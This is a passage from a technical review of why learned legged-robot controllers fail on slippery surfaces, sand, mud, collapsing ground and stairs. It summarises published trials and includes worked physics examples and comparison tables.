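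A wrong speed estimate affects the walking only if the controller receives it as an input. The policies of Lee and colleagues, Miki and colleagues, and Miller and colleagues all receive the estimated body velocity. If the estimate is 1.5 metres per second when the command is 1.0, the policy will probably push less, which happens to help against a slide. The braking error is more dangerous, because a policy that receives an estimate of zero while the body is still moving is likely to place the feet as if the body had stopped. The policies in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* receive the body's rotation and tilt, the joint readings and the command, but not the body's forward speed. This error therefore cannot affect them, but they also have no direct measure of how fast the robot is going.

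### Quicker steps and a different posture

The best-known early test of a learned controller on a wet surface is Lee and colleagues' 2020 whiteboard test, which compared it with ANYmal's older model-based controller. The robot quickly lost its balance, swung its legs wildly and fell under the older controller, but kept walking in the commanded direction under the learned one. The older controller was a strong baseline because it drew on a 2019 project about walking on slippery ground. However, the evidence is a video, without a friction value or a number of runs.

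In 2022, Miki and colleagues had ANYmal step onto a raised slippery platform. The robot began to take faster steps and kept its balance. A friction estimate decoded from the policy's internal state showed that the policy had detected the poor grip. The sliding feet also made the position estimate less accurate, which made the elevation map unstable. The policy then relied on joint and inertial readings until the map stabilized. It had been trained for this in simulation, where 30% of the student policy's training runs included large offsets in the map. The paper gives neither a friction value nor a number of trials for this test, and its graph shows a single run.

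Taking more frequent steps at the same speed reduces slipping because it keeps the legs closer to vertical. A leg whose hip motor exerts no torque pushes along the line from the foot to the hip. At one metre per second, with each contact lasting a quarter of a second, the foot moves from 12.5 centimetres ahead of the hip to 12.5 centimetres behind it. If the hip is 50 centimetres high, T/N reaches 0.25 at both ends. If the robot steps twice as often, each foot travels half as far and the ratio reaches only 0.125. On the greased plate, with a μ of 0.15, the slower gait would slip at the beginning and end of every contact, and the faster one would not slip. Real hip motors do exert torque, so the true ratios differ, but a leg still needs less grip when it sweeps a shorter distance.

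Leaning the body over the supporting leg should have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 2.3-kilogram biped modelled on a penguin. Its controller is not learned. The legs follow fixed rhythmic motions, and only the torso reacts to measurements. On the sheet with a μ of 0.12, the robot moved forward at 0.145 metres per second with its torso held upright and 0.199 when it swung its torso over the supporting leg. With weights placed high in the torso, swinging it raised the speed from 0.227 to 0.261 metres per second and reduced the sideways motion of the feet by almost two-thirds.

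On the rubber floor, the same torso motion hardly changed the speed, and the high weights slowed the robot to about 0.04 metres per second, less than half its speed with low weights. The reversal may be specific to a small robot with curved feet and fixed leg motions. It suggests that a learned controller's gait, if tuned for one level of grip, can work poorly at another, so the policy has to recognise a change in grip before it can respond well.

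### When the response comes too late

Recognising a slip takes time because ordinary steps also produce noisy foot speeds. Liu and colleagues measured how large a slide has to become before software detects it. Their Unitree Go1 robot trotted at up to 0.3 metres per second between the laboratory floor and a lubricated sheet while cameras tracked the true position of one front foot. A standard detector, which signals a slip when the estimated foot speed exceeds a threshold, classified 69.3% of about 200 contacts correctly. A detector that used pressure and motion sensors built into the foot classified 85.9% correctly.

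The difference was greater for small slides. Among the 30 smallest slides that each detector recognised, the average distance was 81 millimetres for the standard detector and 24 millimetres for the sensor foot. A foot sliding at 0.5 metres per second covers these distances in about 0.16 and 0.05 seconds, and each contact lasts about a quarter of a second. The detectors were not connected to the walking controller, so the experiment does not show that earlier detection prevents falls. A learned policy doesn't need an explicit slip detector and may react to weaker signs, but it has to distinguish them from the same noise.

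Meanwhile, the robot tips roughly like an upside-down pendulum, which falls faster the further it leans. If the robot's centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and starts two centimetres to the side of the line between its supporting feet, that distance grows without correction to about three centimetres after a quarter of a second, nine after half a second and 28 after three-quarters.

To stop the fall, the robot has to place its next feet on the far side of its centre of mass, and the faster the body is moving, the further out they must land. This step also needs grip, because the combined ground force has to point roughly at the centre of mass to avoid spinning the body. T/N therefore equals the horizontal distance from the feet to the centre of mass divided by its height. With a μ of 0.1, that distance cannot exceed five centimetres. In this example, the robot needs more than that after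 a little under 0.4 seconds, which leaves time for about one corrective step. On dry concrete with a μ of 0.8, the limit is 40 centimetres, and the robot has more than twice as long. Swinging the body or a leg can gain a little more time on either surface.

A correct response can also come too late if the robot has too little space left to stop. A robot that needs 73 centimetres to stop will reach the edge of a staircase 50 centimetres away even if it brakes at once.

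### Trials on wet, oiled and icy surfaces

More recent trials have covered more surfaces and robots, but few have counted failures. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) provides one of the clearest comparisons. The researchers wrapped the feet of a six-legged robot of about 30 kilograms in plastic and commanded it to move at one metre per second on oil-coated plastic film. They compared two ways of running the same learned policy. In one, the usual simple motor loops followed the policy's joint targets. In the other, a model-based layer adjusted the motor torques 500 times a second to keep the force at each foot within an estimated friction limit.

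With the simple loops, the robot took a second to reach the commanded speed and later slipped so badly that joints collided and exceeded their torque limits. With the friction limit, it reached the speed in 0.3 seconds and rolled by less than two degrees. Both tests used the same network, so the improvement came from how the robot carried out the policy's targets. The researchers do not report how often they repeated the test. Six legs give more support than four, so a quadruped might benefit less from the friction limit, or might need it more.

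*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* reports trials of its two policies on a wet vinyl sheet meant to resemble ice. The researchers alternated between the policies so that any change in the sheet's wetness would affect both about equally. One policy fell three times, always while walking forward, and the other never fell, but both slipped when walking backward. The researchers did not measure the sheet's friction, so it is unclear how far that friction was outside the values used in training.

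The table lists what the papers report about such tests. A dash means that the text gives no figure.

| Test | Surface | μ | Speed (m/s) | Runs and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, quadruped, 2020 | Wet whiteboard | – | – | Runs –; learned controller kept walking, model-based one fell |
| Miki and colleagues, quadruped, 2022 | Raised slippery platform | – | – | Runs –; kept its balance |
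| Miller and colleagues, quadruped, 2025 | Soapy plexiglass | – | – | Runs –; recovered from slips |
| *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, six-legged robot, 2025 | Oiled plastic film | – | 1.0 commanded | Runs –; severe slip without friction limit, steady with it |
| Gu and colleagues, small biped, not learned, 2026 | Polyethylene sheet | 0.12 | 0.15–0.26 | 10–20 per set-up; falls – |
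| *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, quadruped, 2026 | Wet vinyl | – | – | 10 per policy; 3 falls with fixed training friction, none with varied friction |

Only the last test both used a learned controller and counted falls. Kumar et al. and Dai et al. also reported success rates on oiled plastic sheets, but all these trials used different robots and surfaces, so it makes little sense to combine their results into a single failure rate.

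There is even less evidence for claims about real ice. Besides Wu and colleagues' outdoor trials, it consists of a photograph and a video of the six-legged robot walking on an ice rink. How slippery ice is depends on its temperature and any water on top, so without a friction measurement, an operator cannot use a successful walk to predict how the robot will do on another day.

### Slippery patches under one or two feet

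A patch of ice or oil causes a different problem from a floor that is slippery everywhere. A 50-kilogram robot might trot on two diagonal feet, each 15 centimetres to the side of its centreline and carrying half its weight. To brake at two metres per second squared, it needs 100 newtons of friction. If the whole floor has a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, the two feet can supply only about 49 newtons in total, so the robot brakes about half as hard as intended but stays fairly straight.

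If only one foot lands on ice and the other stands on concrete with a μ of 0.8, the foot on ice supplies about 25 newtons of braking force and the other can easily supply the remaining 75. The robot can still brake as planned, but the uneven forces twist its body. A robot about 80 centimetres long and 40 wide turns by roughly four degrees within a quarter of a second, and keeps turning until another foot stops it. This is harmless on a wide floor, but near an open edge it can cause the robot to take its next step over the side.

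If both loaded feet land on the patch, the robot is briefly in the same situation as on a uniformly slippery floor, except that its recent readings come from good ground. The robot can also fall as it leaves the patch. If its centre of mass is 50 centimetres high and it takes no further step, a sideways slide at about 0.7 metres per second gives it enough energy to tip over when its feet suddenly catch on dry floor.

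Where a foot lands also does not fully determine whether it slips. Liu and colleagues found that some contacts on their lubricated sheet did not slip, while lubricant left on the foot caused slips on the dry floor. They therefore classified each contact by how far the foot moved rather than where it landed. A trial that records only whether a robot crossed a patch does not show which contacts slipped.

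Training does not always include sudden changes in friction. In Miki and colleagues' simulation, the friction under the feet occasionally dropped to a low value, so the policy was trained on sudden slips. Miller and colleagues drew a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 1.0 at the start of each simulated run and then kept it constant. A video nevertheless shows Spot, running their policy, coping with sudden changes of grip on the soapy plexiglass and once staying upright after a knee hit the ground. Random pushes during training may have prepared the policy for this.

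## What goes wrong on gravel, sand, mud and snow?

Gravel, sand, mud and snow, unlike ice, change shape when a robot steps on them, so a foot can sink, get caught or lose its support after it has landed. Lowering the friction coefficient in a simulator does not reproduce any of these events.

### How loose ground carries a foot

Sand can behave like a solid or a fluid, and *Failure Mechanisms and Risk Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion on Granular Slopes* (2026) describes this as the basic difficulty of walking on it. *Reinventing the wheel*, a study of wheels for beaches, explains that the grains lock together and resist under a robot's weight. If the load is too great, the grains slide past each other and flow out from under the foot, which sinks to a depth where the sand can hold it.

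Gravel often consists of stones about as large as the foot, so the foot may rest on only two or three of them. If one rolls or tips, the foothold moves suddenly. Mud is fine soil with so much water that it supports little weight, and it sticks to whatever sinks into it. Fresh snow is mostly air and compresses by different amounts from one step to the next. A frozen crust may hold one foot and break under another.

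The simplest law for sand is that resistance grows in proportion to depth. For a flat foot that presses slowly straight down,

F = α × z × A

where F is the upward force, z the depth, A the area of the foot and α the strength of the sand, in newtons per cubic centimetre. Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GM-Loco*, use a three-dimensional version, resistive force theory, to train a humanoid robot. It divides the foot's surface into small patches and adds up their forces, which also depend on how each patch is tilted and which way it moves. In their version α rises with the density of the sand and steeply with the friction between its grains. If the angle of internal friction goes from 20 to 30 degrees at the same density, their formula makes the sand almost four times as strong.

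A foot that lands fast also has to push grains out of the way, and the resistance from this grows with the square of the foot's speed. *Virtual Energy Management for Physical Energy Savings in a Legged Robot Hopping* therefore compares granular ground to a one-directional spring with quadratic damping. The ground pushes back as the foot sinks in but returns little of the energy, so walking on sand drains a robot's battery faster.

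### The pressure under a trotting robot

A 55-kilogram quadruped weighs about 540 newtons. In a trot, two diagonal feet share the weight, so each carries about 270 newtons. If a foot touches the ground over a circle with a radius of three centimetres, the pressure is

270 N / 28.3 cm² ≈ 9.5 N/cm² ≈ 95 kilopascals

A 75-kilogram person standing on one shoe with a contact area of 150 square centimetres exerts a pressure of about 49 kilopascals. The robot is lighter but exerts almost twice the pressure. Its force of 270 newtons is an average over each contact. If the force rises and falls like half a sine wave, it peaks at about 424 newtons, which gives a pressure of about 150 kilopascals.

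Soil gives way when the pressure under a foot exceeds the soil's bearing strength. For wet clay, this is about six times the shear strength, according to a rule of thumb from foundation engineering. Firm clay with a shear strength of 50 kilopascals can carry about 300, so the robot leaves only a shallow print. Soft mud with a shear strength of 5 kilopascals can carry only about 30, so the foot sinks until it meets something firmer. Both shear strengths are illustrative. Doubling the radius of the feet would reduce the average pressure to 24 kilopascals, which the mud could just carry, but the peak pressure of about 37 would still be too high.

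Sand has no single limit of this kind, because it gets stronger with depth. *Scout-Rover cooperation* (2026) reports laboratory tests with a small robot modelled on RHex, a six-legged robot with rotating curved legs. The small robot held a speed of about 0.16 metres per second on sand with a strength above 0.1 newtons per cubic centimetre, but it was at high risk of getting stuck in softer sand. Extra weight made its legs sink deeper and slowed it down.

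That threshold would be useless for the 55-kilogram quadruped. By the simple law, its feet would have to sink 95 centimetres into such sand to get enough support, and its belly would reach the ground first. The sand would have to be more than thirty times as strong to stop the feet after three centimetres. Saying that a robot "can walk on sand" therefore means little without giving the robot's weight, the size of its feet and how tightly the sand is packed.

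### Where training on rigid ground goes wrong

In a simulator with rigid ground, a foot can carry its full load as soon as it touches down. If a real foot must first sink three centimetres and the leg extends at 30 centimetres per second, the foot can't carry that load until 0.1 seconds after touchdown, 40% of the way through a 0.25-second contact. The body drops in the meantime, and it tilts if one side sinks further. If the feet are 30 centimetres apart, a three-centimetre difference in depth tilts the body by almost six degrees, and on snow the next step may tilt it the other way.

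Sand also makes push-off less effective. At one metre per second, a foot sweeps back 25 centimetres relative to the body during a contact. If the sand gives way by five centimetres, the body advances only 20. A state estimator that assumes the foot is fixed then overestimates the speed, as it does on ice. On a slope, gravity pulls the grains downhill, so they resist the foot's push less. The study of sand slopes mentioned above put a six-legged robot on a tiltable bed of sand and distinguished failures dominated by sinking from those dominated by slipping. The two kinds of failure call for different remedies, because larger feet help mainly against sinking and a gentler push helps mainly against slipping.

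Sinking also causes problems when the leg swings forward. A nine-centimetre foot lift clears small obstacles on a hard floor, but a foot that has sunk six centimetres rises only three above the surface and may drag. Mud can also hold the foot down. If no air or water gets underneath, pulling a foot out can take about as much force as pushing it in. For the soft mud in the example, that is about 85 newtons, or 16% of the robot's weight, which the policy does not account for when it swings the leg.

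Finally, unlike rigid ground, some ground gives way after a foot has landed. A loose slab or the roof of a hollow may hold at first and fail only when the robot puts its weight on it. By then, a trotting robot has lifted its other diagonal pair of feet, so it has only one good foothold left.

### Moss, mud, vegetation and loose boards

Despite these problems, the blind controller that Lee and colleagues trained on rigid ground in 2020 never failed in their forest tests. They also measured how soft ground affected its energy use, using the mechanical cost of transport. This is the positive mechanical power of the motors divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed, so a lower number means the robot uses less energy to cover the same distance.

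| Ground | Speed, learned (m/s) | Speed, model-based (m/s) | Cost of transport, learned | Cost of transport, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.452 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 | 0.197 | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Vegetation | 0.248 | – | 1.23 | – |

Compared with moss, the learned controller used 64% more mechanical energy per metre in mud and almost three times as much in vegetation. It receives only a direction to walk in, not a target speed, so no operator told it to slow down. The figures for the model-based controller leave out its failures, so they overstate its performance. Lee and colleagues give no speed or energy figures for snow.

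In an indoor test, the robot walked over a pile of debris with loose boards that came away under its feet. Its feet slipped often, but it stayed up and could walk in every direction, which earlier ANYmal controllers could not do. The paper does not say how many runs this test included. When a front foot caught on a step, the policy lifted it higher on the next swing, up to 22.5 centimetres instead of the usual 12.9. This response, which nobody had programmed, should also help on debris, and it would free a foot from a shallow hole as well as from a step.

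### Training on simulated sand

Choi, Ji and colleagues (2023) argued in *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain* that policies trained on rigid ground were still not usable on soft terrain, especially at high speed, because reinforcement learning generally works poorly outside its training conditions. They therefore added soft ground to the simulator.

Simulating every grain was out of the question. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MILD*, who later extended the method to two-legged robots, note that such a simulation often takes days to compute a single second. Choi and colleagues instead adapted a model from research on jumping robots. When a foot enters sand, the grains directly below it jam into a solid cone that moves down with the foot and grows as it collects more grains. The upward force on the foot is then roughly

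F = F_depth(z) + m′(z) × v² + m(z) × a

Here z is the depth of the foot, v its downward speed and a its downward acceleration. The mass of the jammed grains is m, and m′ is the amount by which this mass grows per unit of depth. The first term is the resistance to slow sinking. The other two are the force needed to set the grains in motion, and the v² term becomes nine times as large when the speed triples. The model therefore predicts that sand resists a fast foot more than a slow one, which a law based only on depth cannot do. A computer can evaluate the formula directly, so it is fast enough to use in training.

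The cone only gives the vertical force. For sideways forces, Choi and colleagues added friction and a resistance that grows with the foot's depth and its distance from where it entered the ground. Kamohara and colleagues criticise this sideways model as rules of thumb without a basis in the physics of grains. The model also spreads the force evenly over the foot, which is reasonable for a quadruped's small foot. Luo and colleagues point out that this is not reasonable for a biped's long sole, which can sink at the toe while the heel stays up.

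On the quadruped RaiBo, the resulting blind policy ran along a beach at about three metres per second with its feet completely buried, according to Popular Science's *This Korean robodog proves running on sand isn't just for 'Baywatch'*. It also ran on grass and on a running track without any change to the controller. The beach speed was about nine times that of Lee and colleagues' robot in mud, but the robots and the ground were different, so the comparison doesn't measure how much simulated sand helped.

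### Trials on sand, foam and artificial lunar soil

*Toward Lunar Legged Robots* (Fuhrer, Church and colleagues, 2026) describes the trouble that Magnecko, a 16-kilogram quadruped, had on loose soil. Its policy had been trained only on rigid ground with ordinary friction. In 2025 the researchers took Magnecko and another robot to LUNA, a hall in Cologne with about 700 square metres of artificial lunar soil. They loosened the soil to a depth of about 20 centimetres, attached a tether that took part of Magnecko's weight to imitate lunar gravity, and had it climb out of a crater.

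Near the rim, both front legs sank in while both hind legs slipped. The operator had to vary the commands to wiggle the robot free, and it then reached the rim. This was technically a success, but an autonomous robot that kept repeating the same command might well have stayed stuck. The tether may also have kept the robot from tipping over, so the test provides little evidence about falls.

Fuhrer and colleagues tried three kinds of feet, including a larger ball and a plate with teeth, and saw little difference in how well the robots walked. How tightly the soil was packed mattered more, and even the larger foot could disappear in deep, loose soil. The toothed plate threw up bigger clouds of dust. The other robot, an ANYmal with its standard controller, completed 11 walks of 20 to 100 metres over mostly flat parts of the field at up to 0.6 metres per second.

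Kamohara and colleagues directly compared training on rigid ground with training on granular ground. They used a Unitree G1, a humanoid of about 35 kilograms, and first tested the policies in a second, more detailed simulator at commanded speeds of 1.0 to 2.5 metres per second. The policy trained on rigid ground completed 98% of runs on simulated basalt grains but none on the softer sand and poppy seeds. Two policies trained with resistive force theory completed every run on all three materials.

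On a real beach volleyball court, all three policies did about equally well up to 1.0 metre per second. The policy trained on rigid ground got much worse at 1.5 and could not walk at higher speeds, while the other two still worked at 2.5. On real basalt, the rigid-trained policy failed at every speed, including 0.5 metres per second, even though it had passed nearly all the simulated runs on that material. The researchers blame the combination of slipping and uneven ground. Their simulated basalt may have been too smooth to show the problem, so modelling the grains well may not be enough to make a soft-ground simulator reliable.

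Training on simulated sand was not always enough either. When the humanoid walked from firmer ground onto a pile of loose sand at 0.5 metres per second, one of the two sand-trained policies dragged its feet through the sand and lost its balance. The other policy, which had an additional network that estimated ground stiffness from recent body readings, kept its feet clear. In simulation, it lifted its feet about 9 centimetres on stiff ground and as much as 16 on soft ground.

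Luo and colleagues found the same weakness on polyurethane foam, which other laboratories can buy in the same grade. With controllers trained on simpler contact models, including rigid ground, their two-legged robot did not lift its feet high enough on medium foam, and either hit its joint limits or lost its balance. They trained another controller on a version of the cone model that divides each sole into 154 elements, each with its own cone. With this controller, the robot completed ten cycles of walking forward and backward at 1.2 metres per second on each of seven surfaces, including sand, grass and three grades of foam, without a failure. Ten cycles are too few to show that it rarely fails, because a controller with a 10% chance of failing each cycle would still complete ten in a row about a third of the time.

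### Ground that collapses after the robot has stepped on it

Sand and foam resist more as a foot sinks in, but ground over a hollow may stop supporting the foot altogether. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2026) trained a Go2-W, a quadruped with a wheel at the end of each leg, to survive such a collapse and back out onto firm ground. The simulator cuts a hole in a rigid floor and holds each wheel up with an artificial force until the collapse begins, without modeling any soil. The simulated ground can vanish suddenly, or sink or slide sideways before it gives way.

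In simulation, the policy avoided a fall in more than 90% of trials at every speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. Two alternatives, which combined a policy trained on firm ground with software that detects a collapse, did so in less than 20%. The policies trained on firm ground could not keep the robot balanced once a wheel had lost its support. Slow detection does not explain the difference, because the detectors could only trigger the retreat command earlier, not delay it.

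The researchers then built gaps 40 centimetres wide into a real floor and covered or filled them with a sponge sheet, a rubber sheet, wooden blocks or plastic balls. They tested each method 25 times on each gap. The new policy averaged a success rate above 80% on three of the gaps. It did worst on the wooden blocks, which slid and fell as the robot drove over their edge, much as rubble does. One alternative almost never succeeded on the two sheets and succeeded in about half the trials or fewer on the blocks and balls. The other failed in most trials on all four gaps.

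Some of the policy's failures come directly from its training. It was trained on collapses only while driving forward, and it succeeded less than 20% of the time when it backed into one. It also sometimes reacted to an ordinary step down as if it were a collapse and retreated, which can leave the robot stuck. This happened in up to 10% of simulated trials on average, depending on the terrain.

### Does soft ground have to be simulated?

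Lee and colleagues concluded from their forest tests that simulating the full variety of the physical world may not be necessary. But Choi, who also had a working robot, is quoted by Popular Science as calling experience close to that of real deforming ground "essential" for a learned controller.

More than one team's results support training on rigid ground, because Kumar and colleagues' trials on sand and mud also succeeded without soft ground in training. Luo and colleagues provide some support too. They compared their biped controller with an earlier one that had trained on varied rigid ground and used a long history of body readings. The earlier controller could walk at all the speeds they measured. Theirs used 22 to 35% less energy, depending on speed, but that affects battery life, not falls.

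Simulating soft ground can also introduce errors. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) reports that its granular model occasionally produced wildly varying contact forces, which could throw the simulated robot into the air or send it sliding. A policy may learn to exploit these errors, as it does other simulator errors.

Speed probably explains most of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' robot moved at about a third of a metre per second in mud, while Choi and colleagues' robot ran at three metres per second on sand. Kamohara and colleagues tested one robot on one surface at speeds between these, and the policy trained on rigid ground kept up at 1.0 metre per second but failed at 1.5. This fits the mechanics, because at higher speed each contact is shorter, so the delay before the ground supports the foot takes up more of it, and the sand's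 resistance to a fast foot differs more from anything in training. The exact speed at which the policy fails will not carry over to quadrupeds, which have smaller feet and more of them. The policy also had no ground estimator, so a better one might cope with higher speeds.

Low speed does not always prevent failure in a policy trained on rigid ground, though. Such a policy failed on basalt at 0.5 m/s, needed help getting out of the lunar crater, and could not handle collapsing ground even at 0.1 m/s. In each case, the ground kept moving after the foot had loaded it. The forest controller's training covered feet that land too low or slide, but not ground that collapses underfoot.

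The results on collapsing ground suggest that training may not need a physical model of soil, as long as it includes the right kind of failure. Kadokawa and colleagues used artificial forces that, they say, do not physically model soil. Their policy still succeeded in 82% of trials in a separate simulation in which loose particles fell away under the wheels. But when the researchers left sudden collapse out of the training and kept the other two kinds of failure, success on sudden collapse dropped below 10%.

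Training on varied rigid ground is therefore a reasonable choice for a slow inspection robot on packed soil or grass. A robot that has to run on sand, climb loose slopes or cross ground that may be hollow should train on ground that gives way. Mud is harder to plan for. Kadokawa and colleagues cite a report that no mud simulator suitable for training controllers was available, so a team whose robot has to cross mud still has to test it in real mud.

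## Why do stairs and edges cause falls?

The shape of stairs can make a robot fall even when none of the surface conditions described so far are present. Stairs are hard and still, and most are dry, but a foot that lands five centimetres off target, which would hardly matter on a flat floor, can end up hanging over an edge.

### A staircase, foot by foot

Miki and colleagues included an ordinary staircase in an indoor obstacle course. Each step was 17 centimetres high and 29 centimetres deep, which gives a slope of about 30 degrees.

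A front foot has to clear the riser before it can land. With Lee and colleagues' blind controller, ANYmal lifts its feet 9 to 14 centimetres on flat ground, depending on the leg, so all four would hit this riser unless the gait changed. Even a foot that lifts high enough can hit the riser if it lifts too late, because it moves forward as it rises.

Next, the foot has to land well inside the tread. The same controller has a base rhythm of 1.25 strides per second, so at its top speed of 0.6 metres per second each foot moves 48 centimetres per stride. Suppose a foot lands in the middle of a tread and the rhythm stays constant. Its next three landings are 4.5, 23.5 and 13.5 centimetres behind the front edge of a tread. The first of these is close to the edge, and every third landing after it is one centimetre closer. The policy can adjust its steps to avoid the edge, but a blind policy can do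 so only after a foot has touched it.

Many quadrupeds have ball-shaped feet, which hold normally as long as the lowest point of the ball is on the tread. If the centre of the ball is beyond the edge, the foot rests on the corner, and the surface it presses against is effectively tilted. For a ball of radius r whose centre is a distance d past the edge, a foot that pushes straight down needs

μ ≥ d / √(r² − d²)

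A foot with a radius of three centimetres needs a μ of 0.35 to avoid slipping when its overhang is one centimetre. With an overhang of two centimetres it needs 0.89, more than the dry concrete in the corridor example provides.

At 0.6 metres per second, hind feet that are 70 centimetres behind the front feet reach each tread more than a second after them. By then the tread is under the body, where the sensors may no longer detect it, so a perceptive controller depends on the heights stored in its elevation map. If a front foot has slipped and shifted the map by five centimetres, a hind foot meant to land 4.5 centimetres inside the edge can end up overhanging it.

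Even if the front legs recover from stepping into a gap, the hind legs may not get across. In *DTC*, Jenelten, He and colleagues (2024) had ANYmal walk at 0.2 metres per second towards a gap 10 centimetres wide, using Miki and colleagues' perceptive controller. The front legs stepped into the gap and recovered, but the hind legs fell in and the robot got stuck.

### The foot-trapping reflex

When a foot catches on a riser, the body keeps moving. A robot walking at 0.6 metres per second with a 0.4-second swing moves 24 centimetres while the foot stays where it is. The leg then lands too far back to support the front of the robot, which pitches forward. Lee and colleagues saw that this often made ANYmal fall when it used its older model-based controller.

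Their learned controller instead uses the reflex mentioned earlier and lifts the caught foot higher on its next swing. In a test with a step 16.8 centimetres high, the left front foot hit the step and then cleared it. The right front foot rose to as much as 18.5 centimetres in such cases, compared with 13.6 on flat ground. While the front legs were on the step, the left hind foot also rose to 16.6 centimetres instead of 13.5, and the right one to 15.9 instead of 9.1.

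To find out what triggers the reflex, the researchers calculated how strongly each past sensor reading influenced the network's output. The influence peaked at the readings from the collision. The policy's two-second history probably matters for the hind legs too. At 0.6 metres per second the robot covers 1.2 metres in that time, so the front foot's collision is still in the history when the hind feet reach the step.

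Engineers had built similar reflexes into older controllers, but these reflexes usually responded only to contact at the foot and missed collisions further up the leg. The learned controller also reacted when an obstacle hit the middle of the shin, because it uses readings from all the joints and the body.

The reflex still starts only after a collision, and the faster the robot walks, the further its body moves before the next swing. It can still work at moderate speeds. Jenelten and colleagues switched off their controller's perception and had ANYmal cross two 18-centimetre-high steps at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 metres per second. The robot, which also used a learned swing reflex, got up and down in all three repetitions. A longer staircase, however, gives small errors more time to build up.

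### How high a step can a robot climb?

In 2022, Miki and colleagues tested how much perception helps ANYmal climb steps. They placed wooden steps between 12 and 36.5 centimetres high in front of the robot and ran 10 trials per height with a fixed speed command, giving it five seconds to get over. With Lee and colleagues' blind controller, the success rate dropped at 20 centimetres, where the front legs began to get stuck often. Even when the front legs got onto the step, the hind legs often did not follow.

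The perceptive controller was reliable on steps up to 30.5 centimetres high. It lifted the front feet before they touched the step and leaned the body forward so that the hind legs could swing over the edge. In most of its failures up to that height, the robot stepped aside instead of climbing, and did not fall. Above 32 centimetres it hesitated to walk forward, which the researchers attribute to such steps being heavily penalized in training. Stepping aside is harmless in a laboratory, but it could take the robot over the edge of a staircase without a side wall.

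Perception also made the robot faster. With it, the robot crossed a 20-centimetre step without noticeably slowing from its usual 1.2 metres per second, while the blind controller was stopped by the step. On the obstacle course, the blind controller got stuck repeatedly, and the researchers had to lift and push the robot.

Later results make the difference between blind and perceptive controllers look less fundamental. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a Go2 with a blind policy climbed a 30-centimetre obstacle in 17 of 20 trials, although the obstacles in its training were at most 27.5 centimetres high. The Go2 is much smaller than ANYmal, and its target body height during training was only 38 centimetres.

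| Controller | Robot | Step height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, blind, with a 10-kilogram load | ANYmal | 13.4 cm | Highest step crossed, 10 trials per height |
| The same controller without the load, tested by Miki and colleagues | ANYmal | 20 cm | Success rate drops, 10 trials per height |
| Miki and colleagues, perceptive | ANYmal | 30.5 cm | Reliable up to this height, 10 trials per height |
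| Jenelten and colleagues, with planned footholds | ANYmal | About 40 cm | Reliable up to this height, trials – |
| The same policy with a different planner | ANYmal | 48 cm | 5 of 5 |
| Wu and colleagues, blind | Go2 | 30 cm | 17 of 20 |
| Built-in controller and three other learned controllers, tested by Wu and colleagues | Go2 | 30 cm | 0 of 20 each |

The load in the first row was 22.7% of the robot's weight and was not used in training. With this load, the older model-based controller could not get the robot over any step. A maximum step height therefore applies only to the robot and load tested, and an inspection robot carrying extra instruments may not be able to climb as high.

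All these tests used a single step or block. If each attempt were independent, a robot that climbs a single step 90% of the time would get up a flight of 12 equally difficult steps about 28% of the time.

### Why going down is harder

A blind robot climbing stairs hits the first riser before it puts weight on the higher step, so the collision warns it of the change in height. On the way down, it can detect the edge only when its foot doesn't meet the ground where expected. Miki and colleagues tested ANYmal on a two-step staircase with its sensors covered. On the way up, it touched the first riser, adjusted its gait and climbed on. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but it kept its balance and its hind feet then stepped down softly. With working sensors, it placed its front feet softly too.

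If the front of a robot fell freely through 17 centimetres, it would land at about 1.8 metres per second. The legs still on the upper step slow the fall, so the real impact is milder, but the body is already pitching forward when it happens.

The slope makes this worse. Suppose a robot's front and hind feet are 70 centimetres apart and its centre of mass is 50 centimetres from the slope. If it faces down the 30-degree staircase with its body parallel to the slope, its front feet carry about 92% of its weight. Its centre of mass is only five centimetres behind them horizontally, so it can tip over its front feet if it brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, a fifth of the deceleration in the sudden stop considered for wet floors.

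A robot that pitches forward while climbing stairs soon hits the next step, but a robot going down has nothing in front of it to stop the fall. It can reduce the risk somewhat by bending its hind legs and stretching its front legs, which moves its centre of mass back. To level the body in this example, the front legs would have to reach 35 centimetres lower than the hind legs, and few robots have that much spare leg range.

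Some policies can recover from an unexpected drop. Wu and colleagues show their blind Go2 walking off flat ground onto a descending staircase and regaining its balance, and they report reliable recovery from drops of 60 centimetres. They do not say how many trials they ran for either. Even a light robot that survives a drop can injure someone further down the stairs.

### Turning on stairs, and stairs with gaps

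If the same robot turns sideways on the staircase, its feet are only about 40 centimetres apart along the slope. If its body stayed parallel to the stairs, its centre of mass would be about eight centimetres beyond the downhill feet, and it would tip over. To avoid this, it has to bend its uphill legs and stretch its downhill ones. As it turns around, different legs become the uphill and downhill ones, so it has to keep adjusting them while also finding a tread for each foot.

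Miki and colleagues note that Boston Dynamics' Spot has a special stair mode, which requires the robot to face the stairs properly. Their own learned controller needs no such mode, and a video shows ANYmal crossing stairs sideways and diagonally and turning around on them. The video does not show how often the controller fails.

Many indoor staircases turn at a landing. In *Learning Transferability* (2026), Huang, Huang and Hou trained a simulated Go2 on a stepped pyramid, a common training terrain, and then on a U-shaped staircase. The robot reached the top when the reward included a penalty for stalling. The policy also worked on simulated straight, L-shaped and spiral stairs. In *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026), by the same researchers, the robot instead learns to follow the centreline of the staircase. This would help on a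 spiral staircase, where the treads narrow towards the inside and leave less room for each foot.

Open stairs have no risers, so a foot that swings too low passes under the tread and the shin hits the edge. Lifting the foot can then press it against the underside of the tread. An elevation map cannot show the space under a tread. Miki and colleagues included open stairs in their training, as well as standard, ledged and random ones, but they say their controller cannot free a leg from a narrow hole.

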